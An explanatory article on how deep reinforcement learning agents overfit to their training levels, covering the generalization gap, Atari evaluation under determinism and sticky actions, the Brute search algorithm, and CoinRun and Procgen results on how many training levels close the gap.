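# Overfitting of deep reinforcement learning agents to their training environments

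## What overfitting means for a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions, guided only by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program stores what it learns in a neural network. The method has produced programs that play video games from the raw screen image, control simulated robots and beat leading human players at board games. These programs often overfit, meaning they score near the maximum on the levels they practised on but do badly on other levels that a person would consider similar.

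The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, and chooses an action. The environment then changes state and gives the agent a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy maps its observations to an action, or to a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as when a game character dies or time runs out, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The value function is the agent's estimate of the return it will collect from a given state onward. In a game, this estimate might be high when the character is next to a prize and low when it is about to hit an obstacle.

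A level is one instance of an environment, with its own layout, objects and starting state. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program builds each level from one of 2^32 random seeds, a method called procedural generation, and the same seed always yields the same level. In the more general terms of *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a level corresponds to a "context", a seed or set of parameters that stays fixed throughout an episode. The context can determine where things are, how they move, what the screen looks like and what earns reward.

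### How DQN and PPO learn

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the value of each action, meaning the return that follows it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) fed the last four screen images of an Atari game into a network that outputs one such estimate for each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally acts at random to explore. It stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, moving each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

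Actor-critic methods directly train a policy, called the actor, and use a learned value function, called the critic, as a baseline. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable if it leads to less. The baseline reduces the noise in these updates without biasing them, as Jiang (2023) explains in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*.

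*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes over that batch to improve the policy. Repeated passes can change the policy too much, so the training objective gives no benefit for moving an action's probability outside a fixed band around its old value. In the best-performing setting, the band ran from 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability.

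### The generalization gap

Take a policy π and a set of levels L. Chance may enter both through the policy and through the environment, so the natural score on a single level is the expected return there. Averaging that over the levels in L, each weighted by how often it comes up, gives R(π, L), the expected return over the set. The generalization gap is then

Gap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, held-out levels)

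where held-out levels are levels the agent never trains on. Kirk and colleagues give the same definition and note that it reverses the order used in supervised learning, where one subtracts the training loss from the test loss. An agent maximizes return, a classifier minimizes loss, and in both cases a positive gap means worse performance on new material.

In a simple example of the formula, an agent starts in the middle cell of a corridor seven cells long. It can step left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. A lamp marks one end as the goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching that end and 0 for reaching the other. A generator makes each level by picking a wall colour from a very large palette and placing the lamp at either end with equal probability. The agent trains on ten such corridors, all of different colours.

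Two different policies score perfectly on these ten levels. One walks towards the lamp. The other ignores the lamp and has memorised a direction for each of the ten wall colours, such as left for red and right for blue. In a new corridor with an unfamiliar wall colour, the second policy still outputs a direction, but that direction is unrelated to the coin toss, so the agent finds the goal half the time. Its return is 1.0 in training and 0.5 on new corridors, a gap of 0.5. The lamp-following policy has a return of 1.0 on both, so its gap is 0.

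An agent that steps at random also has a gap of zero. By symmetry, it ends at the lamp in half of all corridors, old or new, so its average training and test returns are both 0.5. Kirk and colleagues make this point about random policies in general and recommend using the gap to supplement the test return, never to replace it. In the corridors, the test return also shows that the memorizing agent, which is flawless in training, does no better than chance on new levels.

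Nobody can compute these expectations exactly for a game with billions of levels, so experimenters estimate them by averaging. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate for N training seeds and M test seeds:

Estimated gap = (1/N) Σ (return on training seed i) − (1/M) Σ (return on test seed j)

They used M = 100. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each score over 10,000 episodes, drawing a new level for every episode. For the memorizing agent, each new corridor is a coin toss, so the standard error of its test return is 0.5/√M, which is 0.05 with 100 corridors and 0.005 with 10,000. Reducing this error requires more corridors, because a fixed policy gets the same result every time it replays a corridor without randomness. Training adds further uncertainty, since ten other corridors might have produced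 a different policy. For this reason, Cobbe and colleagues repeated their whole experiment five times with newly generated training sets.

### How this differs from overfitting in supervised learning

An image classifier overfits when it makes far fewer errors on the labelled pictures it trained on than on new ones. The memorizing agent fails in much the same way, but it produces its own training data by acting, whereas the classifier's pictures were collected before training. Mnih and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the training samples come mainly from the left-hand side while the network gives moving left the highest value, then shift to the right when the network's estimates do.

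The loop can itself create the false pattern that the agent then learns. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, constructed a small case. The agent starts at one of the four tips of a cross and must reach the centre, and each of the four training levels has its own starting tip and its own background colour. An agent that has stopped exploring sees only the best route in each level, and along those routes the colour predicts the correct action perfectly. An agent that also wanders to the other tips sees every colour together with several different correct actions, and the correlation vanishes. The levels are identical in both cases. (Wandering would not rescue the agent in the corridors, where the lamp stays put and the colour predicts the right move from every cell. There it needs more corridors.)

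Because an agent's data depend on its behaviour, it is also not enough to adapt the supervised test in the most obvious way, by recording the agent's experience and keeping part of it out of the learning updates. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this checks only how well the agent uses the data it has collected, so an agent that had explored a tiny part of the game could pass.

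In reinforcement learning, a training example could mean a whole level or a single time step within it. Cobbe and colleagues trained each of their main CoinRun agents for 256 million time steps regardless of the number of levels, so agents trained on the smallest set, of 100 levels, averaged 2.56 million steps per level. With two actions and an episode of 20 steps, even a single seed can be played in 2^20, or about a million, different ways. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) asked whether this abundance of states might make overfitting less of a problem than in supervised learning. They found that it did not, as their agents memorized training mazes even when the rewards in them were random.

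The corridor example suggests why. Playing ten corridors 100,000 times each yields at least three million observations but only ten independent pairings of wall colour and goal. For any feature that stays constant throughout a level, the effective sample size is the number of levels, and in some games an agent needs thousands of them.

### Three kinds of test

The test in the corridor example uses new levels from the same generator. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested their maze agents this way, with one pool of seeds for training and a separate pool for testing. Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games, is used in a similar way. Its standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and then score it zero-shot, meaning without further learning, on the full range of levels. Because the training and test levels come from the same distribution, they differ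 in difficulty only by chance, so a gap between training and test scores that is larger than sampling error is evidence of overfitting to the training levels.

Other tests change the rules or the appearance of the game. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau call this out-of-task generalization, and distinguish it from the within-task generalization tested with new seeds. Kirk and colleagues sort environments by whether the states, dynamics, observations or reward vary. In the corridor, one might replace painted walls with brick, make the floor slippery, or move the reward to the unlit end. Moving the reward would be unfair unless the agent received some sign of it, because otherwise no policy could take the change into account. Altered games can also differ in difficulty. If enemies move faster, even a perfect player may score less, so a fall in return can reflect the added difficulty as well as overfitting.

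A tester can also keep a familiar level and place the agent in a state it has not encountered there. This is close to what "generalization" used to mean in reinforcement learning, when researchers mostly studied learning within one environment. How much this test can show depends on which states the tester picks.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues divide the valid states of a game into three classes. In a valid state, the rules of the game determine what happens next, which excludes screens of random pixels. On-policy states are those the agent has more than some small probability of encountering when it follows its own policy from the usual starting states. Off-policy but reachable states are not on-policy, but some other policy would encounter them. Unreachable states are those that no sequence of actions in the training environment can produce.

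Suppose one of the ten training corridors has red walls and the lamp on the left. For an agent that walks left there, the middle cell and the cells to its left are on-policy. The cells on the right are off-policy but reachable, since one wrong step leads to them. A red corridor with the lamp on the right is unreachable, because nothing the agent does can move the lamp. If the memorizing agent is placed there, it walks left and scores 0. On corridors of new colours, its return of 0.5 matched a random agent's, but here it does worse than a random agent because the memorized rule sends it the wrong way every time.

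Witty and colleagues justify testing on unreachable states with the example of an agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state and infers nothing about one state from another. With enough exploration, it will visit every reachable state and learn the right action in each, so it will pass any test limited to on-policy and off-policy states. Most observers would not say that it generalizes, and a test on unreachable states would reveal this. Such tests also suit an outside evaluator who has the game but no record of the training, and so cannot tell which off-policy states the agent visited.

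Held-out levels usually consist of states the agent cannot reach during training, but generating them with a separate seed does not guarantee this. In Four Rooms, a grid game that Weltevrede and colleagues use, a level consists of a goal position, a set of doorways and a starting position. If a held-out level differs from a training level only in its starting position, the agent could have walked to that position during training, so more exploration trivially improves the test score. However, the agent does not necessarily know every reachable state. With four actions to choose from, random play reaches a state that requires 20 particular moves in a row about once in a trillion attempts.

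A tester can easily produce off-policy states by letting the agent play for a while and then forcing 10 or 20 random actions on it, or by giving it control in the middle of a game that a person or another agent began. Producing unreachable states requires access to the simulator, which Witty and colleagues got by rebuilding the Atari game Amidar.

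## Why scores on the training environment can mislead

Researchers have most often tested deep reinforcement learning agents on a benchmark that reserves no levels for testing, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The ALE lets an agent play Atari 2600 games through an emulator, choosing from up to 18 joystick actions and receiving the new screen image and any points scored. In a typical experiment, a researcher trains an agent on one game, such as Asterix, reports its score on that same game, and trains a new agent for the next game. Each game amounts to a single level because, in its default setting, it always begins in the same state. The published score therefore estimates R(π, training levels), the first term of the generalization gap, but researchers don't measure the second term.

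### How the practice arose

The ALE's designers proposed dividing the games into training and test sets. Researchers would tune an algorithm on a few training games, then run it, ideally once, on test games they had not used for tuning. The agent, however, still trains on each test game before being scored on it. In the first ALE results, agents trained for a fixed number of episodes, after which the experimenters switched learning off and averaged the score over further episodes of the same game.

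Later work followed the procedure used for the 2015 version of DQN. DQN's developers trained each agent for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, tested the policy at intervals and reported the best policy's score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) objected that this hides unstable learning, since an agent can reach a high score and then get worse. They recommended dropping the separate evaluation and reporting the average score over the last training episodes, which would favor agents that keep improving.

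Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) used *Dopamine*, a software framework for deep reinforcement learning experiments, to compare agents' scores during training with their scores in separate evaluation runs. They found little difference and concluded that training curves are sufficient. However, during evaluation the agent played the same game it had trained on, only without learning and with fewer random actions (0.1% instead of 1%). The comparison therefore doesn't test how the agent would play an unfamiliar level.

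### Why a deterministic emulator rewards memorization

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how programmers made games vary without one. Many games computed pseudo-random numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value stored in the cartridge, and advanced the sequence once per frame, even on the title screen. The time a person took to press start varied slightly, so each game came out differently. Other games used the player's moves as the source of variation.

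A program that starts instantly supplies no such delay. Resetting the emulator can also leave its timers and memory in different states, but the ALE contains code that prevents this and guarantees a single starting configuration. From there, in almost all games, the next state follows from the current state and the action:

s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁) = f(f(s₀, a₀), a₁), and so on.

Since the starting state s₀ never changes, the list of actions determines every later state and the return. If an agent that watches the screen scores 5,000 points, replaying its actions without looking at the screen will also score 5,000. The best fixed list of actions therefore scores the same as the best policy that looks at the screen.

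A fixed list of actions is an open-loop policy, because nothing that happens in the game affects the next action. A closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what it observes. Outside an emulator, exact sequences of states and actions are usually difficult or impossible to reproduce, so an open-loop policy soon goes wrong. In the deterministic Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), it can still get a high score, so the score alone does not show whether a policy is open-loop or closed-loop.

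### The Brute

Some of Machado's co-workers designed an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this determinism. It builds a search tree and uses no neural network. Each node represents one history, meaning everything that has happened since the game began, and the root represents a game that has just been reset.

1. From the root, the Brute takes the action with the highest recorded value at each node. With a small probability it takes a random action instead. This probability falls as visits to a node accumulate, so the early moves gradually settle.
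2. Once a random action leads off the recorded tree, the Brute has no values to go by and plays at random until the episode ends. It adds each new history to the tree, along with the rewards.
3. It then works back from the last node to the root, updating the value of each action a taken after history h to q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b). Here r is the reward, h′ is the history that followed, and the maximum runs over the next actions b. Untried actions count as minus infinity.
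4. The game resets and the next round begins.

Suppose the first episode, played at random, scores 100. The second repeats the first's actions until it deviates at random, and it scores 130. The value at the root rises to 130, and the third episode starts from the second's sequence. If the second episode had scored only 80, the Brute would have gone back to the first sequence. The Brute needs to try a sequence only once, because the same actions always produce the same result.

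The histories include screen images, but the Brute uses them only to tell one history from another. In a deterministic game it doesn't need them even for that, since the actions determine the images.

The Brute's success is surprising because it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible action sequences. Machado and colleagues capped episodes at 18,000 frames, or five minutes, and had each action last five frames. A full episode thus has 3,600 decisions among 18 actions, which allows 18^3600, or about 10^4519, different sequences. Their limit of 50 million frames allowed about 2,800 full-length episodes. According to them, the Brute succeeds because a single action has little effect in most of the games, so a search can concentrate on improving one promising sequence.

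The table gives average scores over the last 100 training episodes. The "sticky" columns come from a second experiment, described below, in which the environment sometimes repeated the previous action.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
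| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost clearly in the other three. Bellemare and colleagues had reported in 2015 that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. That comparison used a different evaluation protocol, so the two results do not contradict each other. Averaging over training episodes probably also lowers the Brute's score, because the average includes the effects of its random deviations, which a replay of its best sequence would not.

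These results show that on many of these games, a program that has learned nothing about the objects in the game can match or beat one that has learned to respond to the screen. Neither result shows that DQN memorizes action sequences.

### Adding randomness to the games

Researchers responded by making the games less predictable, in several ways that differ in how much determinism they leave in place.

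**No-op starts** begin each episode with a random number of actions that do nothing (no-ops), usually from 0 to 30, so that the game's moving parts are in a different position when the agent takes over. DQN was evaluated this way in 2015, and according to *Go-Explore* (2019), most later Atari papers adopted no-op starts as a main source of randomness. A single memorized sequence no longer works, but there are at most 31 different starts and everything after the start is still deterministic, so a program can memorize one sequence for each. In Freeway, initial no-ops have no effect.

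With **human starts**, the agent takes over partway through a game that a person began. The ALE replays a stored series of the person's commands and then hands control to the policy (*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, 2021). This puts the agent in much more varied situations than a few idle frames do. But the rest of the game is still deterministic, and Machado and colleagues expect methods like the Brute to still do well. Someone also has to pick the starting points, which can introduce bias, and scores from different starts are not comparable. In Pong, for example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game, but not if it takes over late.

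**Random actions.** The environment can also, with a small probability, replace the agent's chosen action with a random one. Unlike a change to the starting state, this affects the whole episode. The drawback is that even a good policy can lose lives because of a random action. In Q*bert, for example, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can send it over the edge. The software library OpenAI Gym took a milder approach and varied the number of frames each action lasts.

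**Sticky actions.** Machado and colleagues proposed this rule as the standard and built it into a new version of the ALE. On every frame, the emulator either carries out the agent's chosen action a_t or repeats the action it executed on the frame before:

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς
A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

With the stickiness ς set to 0.25, if the agent switches to a new action and stays with it, the old one persists for exactly k more frames with probability ς^k(1 − ς). The new action takes effect at once 75% of the time and one frame late about 19% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a frame. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* compares this effect to human players' inability to time their moves to the exact frame.

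The agent can also try to cancel an action it has already sent. If it is about to hop off the pyramid in Q*bert, it can send a no-op before it lands, and the hopping action will probably stop in time. Under a fixed random delay, the old action would continue until the delay ended, whatever the agent did.

A delay averaging a third of a frame is enough to ruin a memorized sequence. If a sequence switches between actions 100 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Each late switch also creates a history that the Brute has probably never recorded, so it plays at random. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 62% of its score in Beam Rider and at least 87% in the other four games. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%, and two of them rose slightly. A simpler learning method that used hand-designed screen features lost 1% to 19%.

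The scores in the DQN columns come from training episodes, so the agents in the sticky experiment also learned with sticky actions. The comparison shows that DQN can learn under this randomness, but not that a DQN agent trained without it would cope with it. Hausknecht and Stone tested something closer to that question with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. They evolved one version in the deterministic emulator and another with random disturbances, then tested both on 61 games with increasing amounts of randomness. The version evolved in the deterministic emulator did significantly worse under even mild randomness. The other version scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when randomness was added.

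Sticky actions were also supposed to leave the games equally difficult for agents that do not rely on determinism, and they roughly do. Across 60 games, Machado and colleagues saw lower scores than in earlier publications only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Castro and colleagues found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, an improved version of it, though Rainbow stayed ahead. Their framework uses sticky actions by default, but the published results for DQN, Rainbow and two other DQN successors were obtained without them. Anyone comparing Atari scores from different papers should check this setting first.

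Measures such as random starts and sticky actions still test the agent on levels it trained on. Sticky actions expose a policy that doesn't use the screen, but a policy can use the screen and still depend on having trained on that level. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that neural agents that had overfitted to their training mazes still scored high on them under both random starts and sticky actions.

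### The case against single-environment scores

Criticism of the practice is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) worried that algorithm designers could overfit to a benchmark. A designer with a simulator can try any number of learning rates, starting values and state representations on the same benchmark that will later supply the score. The algorithm may then succeed largely because of what the designer has learned about that one environment. Whiteson and colleagues call this environment overfitting. In their extreme example, someone enters an algorithm for Mountain Car, a familiar test problem, that already contains the best policy, so without learning anything it beats every competitor that does learn.

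Their remedy was a "generalized environment", a set of environments Θ with a probability distribution μ over it, from which the evaluator draws a new environment for each trial. In a helicopter control competition that worked this way, the task was always to hover near a fixed point, but the wind differed from trial to trial and the agent had to adapt to it. In the open version of the method, designers may draw as many practice environments as they like. In the secret version, they get a fixed set and a third party tests the agent on others. The secret version resembles the use of training and held-out levels, except that agents could keep learning during the test, so their scores were not zero-shot.

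Whiteson and colleagues thought that the more familiar kind of overfitting, in which a policy fits the data it has seen too closely, was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, because an evaluator with a simulator can always generate fresh data. But as with the ten corridors, extra episodes help only if they bring new situations, and the deterministic ALE restarted every game from the same state.

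By 2017, Machado and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the ALE. The standard suite had only about 60 games, so methods could overfit to the suite as a whole. Researchers had also applied the original split between tuning games and test games inconsistently. Some chose hyperparameters (the settings fixed before learning starts) using every game, and others tuned them separately for each game. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues went further and recommended separate training and test data even for environments that are already noisy.

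### The case for them

The main defence is that an ALE score was meant to measure the learning algorithm, rather than the policy it learns for any one game. The benchmark tests whether one algorithm, with one group of settings and no game-specific information, can learn dozens of games that were not designed with it in mind. On this view, an algorithm generalizes if it also learns well on games that its designers did not use for tuning. A researcher can check that by choosing hyperparameters on the five original training games and reporting results on the rest. Testing on held-out levels would instead measure how well the policy generalizes.

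This defence is sound if researchers keep the tuning games separate, but it also limits what a score can support. The training score is the right evidence for a claim about learning, such as "This algorithm learned to score 3,500 points in Asterix". It is weak evidence for "This agent can play Asterix", which suggests that the agent would still manage if the game started differently or played slightly differently.

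Some controllers will only ever run in the exact environment where they trained, and for these the training score is the right measure. Whiteson and colleagues define fitting as specializing in the conditions one cares about at the expense of others, which is always desirable, and overfitting as specializing in the test at the expense of the conditions one cares about. They add that single-environment applications are rarer than they seem, because if the environment is completely known in advance, there is nothing left to learn and a planning method could compute the policy. Relying on the training score also assumes that the simulator matches the real environment in every detail that affects the policy, including timing. Running the trained agent with sticky actions is an easy way to check whether it depends on exact timing.

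Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues criticize memorization but accept that it can be useful. People rely on muscle memory to act quickly without thinking through each movement. But it can also make adapting harder. In their example, an experienced rider can take months to relearn how to ride a bicycle altered so that turning the handlebars left steers the wheel right.

Determinism is also useful for checking results. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that individual sources of randomness in training can by themselves cause large differences in results, and recommended removing them so that others can repeat an experiment exactly. The game can still include randomness if the simulator draws its sticky actions from a seeded random number generator, which makes the experiment repeatable while the agent still faces unpredictable events.

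### How common the practice still is

Scoring agents on the games they trained on was still normal in 2025. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the ALE as one of the most used benchmarks, even though many researchers now consider it saturated. Researchers usually take the average score per episode throughout training, convert it to a percentage-like scale based on one human tester's scores, and average the results over many games. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had become common to test agents on dozens of tasks, with the equivalent of 30 days of experience on each.

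The ALE's designers proposed tuning agents on one set of games and evaluating them on another. Castro reports that this practice has become less common and that papers now present results on a single set. Many papers also use only some of the games to save computing time, and their selections vary. When Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, their ranking could change depending on which games were selected.

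This is the judgement of one experienced researcher at Google DeepMind, not a count of papers, and it mainly concerns Atari. Benchmarks such as Procgen have separate test levels built in. But newcomers still encounter the subject through the older Atari benchmark. For example, Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* introduces DQN with the Atari games.

Castro recommends that researchers state which games they used for tuning and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation games. This would restore the original safeguard against tuning to the test, but each agent would still be scored on the same game it trained on.

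## How the gap shrinks as training levels are added

The simplest way to get held-out levels is to choose a game with enough levels to reserve some for testing. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) uses 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which a character runs and jumps towards the right-hand end of each level. It splits them into 47 training levels and 11 test levels. The games group levels that have the same textures and objects into zones, and every test level shares a zone with at least one training level. The agent is therefore tested mostly on familiar objects in new layouts.

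The Sonic benchmark lets an agent train for a further million time steps on each test level, so it is not a zero-shot test. The agent's score is its average over those steps. Reaching the end of a level earns 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. A PPO agent trained jointly on all 47 training levels averaged 5,084 points on them by the end of that training, and 3,128 on the test levels. PPO agents that started from scratch on the test levels averaged 1,489, so joint training helped. Four people who had practised on the training levels for two hours averaged 7,438 on the test levels.

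The 5,084 figure comes from the last ten episodes on each training level, while the 3,128 figure covers a period in which the agent was still learning, so the difference between them is not a generalization gap. The scores during joint training are a clearer sign of overfitting. After about 50 million steps, the agent kept improving on the training levels, but its test scores stopped rising with them. Its zero-shot scores on the test levels barely rose after the first few million steps of a run that lasted hundreds of millions.

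Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on as few as one level. One of their games is a simplified *Zelda*, in which the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. It has five levels designed by people, and the researchers wrote a program that generates more. They trained agents for 60 million steps with A2C, an actor-critic method, and compared them with a policy that picks actions at random. The table gives average scores.

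| Trained on | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Hard generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Level 4 | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 5.93 | 0.07 |
| Levels 0–3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Hard generated levels | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| Nothing (random policy) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
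| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agents trained on one level scored 6.97 and 5.93 on that level and at most 0.99 on any other. In six of the ten other cases, they did worse than the random policy. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but fixed behavior can easily be worse than acting randomly, as with the memorizing agent that walked the wrong way in the red corridor. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth to 1.91, less than a quarter of the maximum.

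### CoinRun

Few games come with thousands of hand-made levels, but a program can generate them. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that they could vary the number of training levels while keeping everything else the same. The coin is the only source of reward, so the average return amounts to the percentage of levels the agent solves. For each level, the generator randomly picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects the level's length and number of obstacles. The character dies if it touches an obstacle. The agent sees a small colour image centred on the character, with two squares painted in the corner to show its speed.

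Cobbe and colleagues trained eight PPO agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth got a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, tested it zero-shot, and ran five repetitions with each of two neural networks. One was the three-layer image network from the 2015 version of DQN, which they call the Nature network after the journal that published it. The other was a deeper network from the IMPALA system. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, with gaps in percentage points computed before rounding.

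| Training levels | Nature, train | Nature, test | Gap | IMPALA, train | IMPALA, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
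| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The IMPALA agents trained on 500 levels solved 99.2% of those levels and 80.3% of new ones. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 levels cut failures on new levels by 40%, and doubling it again to 4,000 cut them by more than half, leaving little room for further improvement.

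Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the IMPALA agents' gap shrank almost entirely because their test score rose by 31 points, while their training score fell by only about one. The Nature agents' gap shrank by nearly as much, but a third of that came from a 10-point fall in training score, because the smaller network couldn't master thousands of levels in the training time it had. The gap fell below two points at 4,000 levels with IMPALA, but only at 16,000 with Nature.

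Even the agents trained on 100 levels solved two-thirds of new ones. For comparison, an agent that cannot see the screen gets the coin in about half the levels of the slightly different version of CoinRun now in Procgen.

### Two games that need memory

Cobbe and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment three times on each of two more games. Both games require the agent to remember where it has been, so the researchers gave the IMPALA network an additional component that carries information from one time step to the next.

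In RandomMazes, the agent searches for the exit of a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide and sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it. After 256 million steps, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the gap between the two rates was still 12 points. It fell below two points only at 64,000 mazes, 16 times as many levels as the IMPALA agents needed in CoinRun.

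CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns a bonus of 9. The game is much harder, and agents had not finished learning it after 2 billion training steps, about eight times as many as in CoinRun.

| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
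| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

With 6,400 training levels, the gap had almost vanished, but the agents were still far from good. Their test score rose by another third as the training set grew to 409,600 levels, and an agent trained on unlimited levels for about 6 billion steps reached a score of 20.

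### Procgen

CoinRun is one game, and its curve might be unusual, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, which contains CoinRun and 15 other generated games. In BigFish the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, and in Heist it collects coloured keys to reach a gem behind matching locks. The generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear, but nothing random happens once a level has started. All the games use the same 15 actions and the same image size, so one program can train on any of them.

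Each game has an easy and a hard version. Under the protocol for the easy version, agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps. For the hard version, they train on 500 levels, usually for 200 million steps, which takes about eight times as much computing power. The full range of levels used for testing includes the training levels, but *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), which recently used the same protocol, notes that they make up a negligible fraction of it.

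Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents with the IMPALA network on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from the hard versions of the Procgen games. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to small sets, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the suite, reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in all 16 games before they began to generalize.

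The figure of 10,000 training levels applies to the most demanding games and depends on how small a gap counts as closed. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) replotted the curves for two of the games, Ninja and Climber, and concluded that both need more than 10,000 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels for the standard test partly because testing a full range of level counts every time would take too much computation, and partly because generalization begins near 500. Agents in this test are therefore deliberately given too few levels to generalize well. A gap between training and test performance is normal, and does not by itself show that an agent would still overfit with 20 times as many levels.

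### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, a model's performance on its training data usually gets worse as the dataset grows, because the model has more examples to fit. The Nature agents in CoinRun followed this pattern up to 8,000 levels. In many Procgen games, however, the training score starts to rise once the training set passes a certain size. In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score falls from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rises to 16.0 with unlimited levels.

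Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training performance to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels are much easier than others, and an untrained agent, acting almost at random, earns its first rewards on the easy ones. If it learns a general skill there, such as jumping over a gap, it can use that skill on harder levels where it would never have reached a reward by chance. Agents are more likely to learn general skills from a larger training set, and those skills also help them on the training levels.

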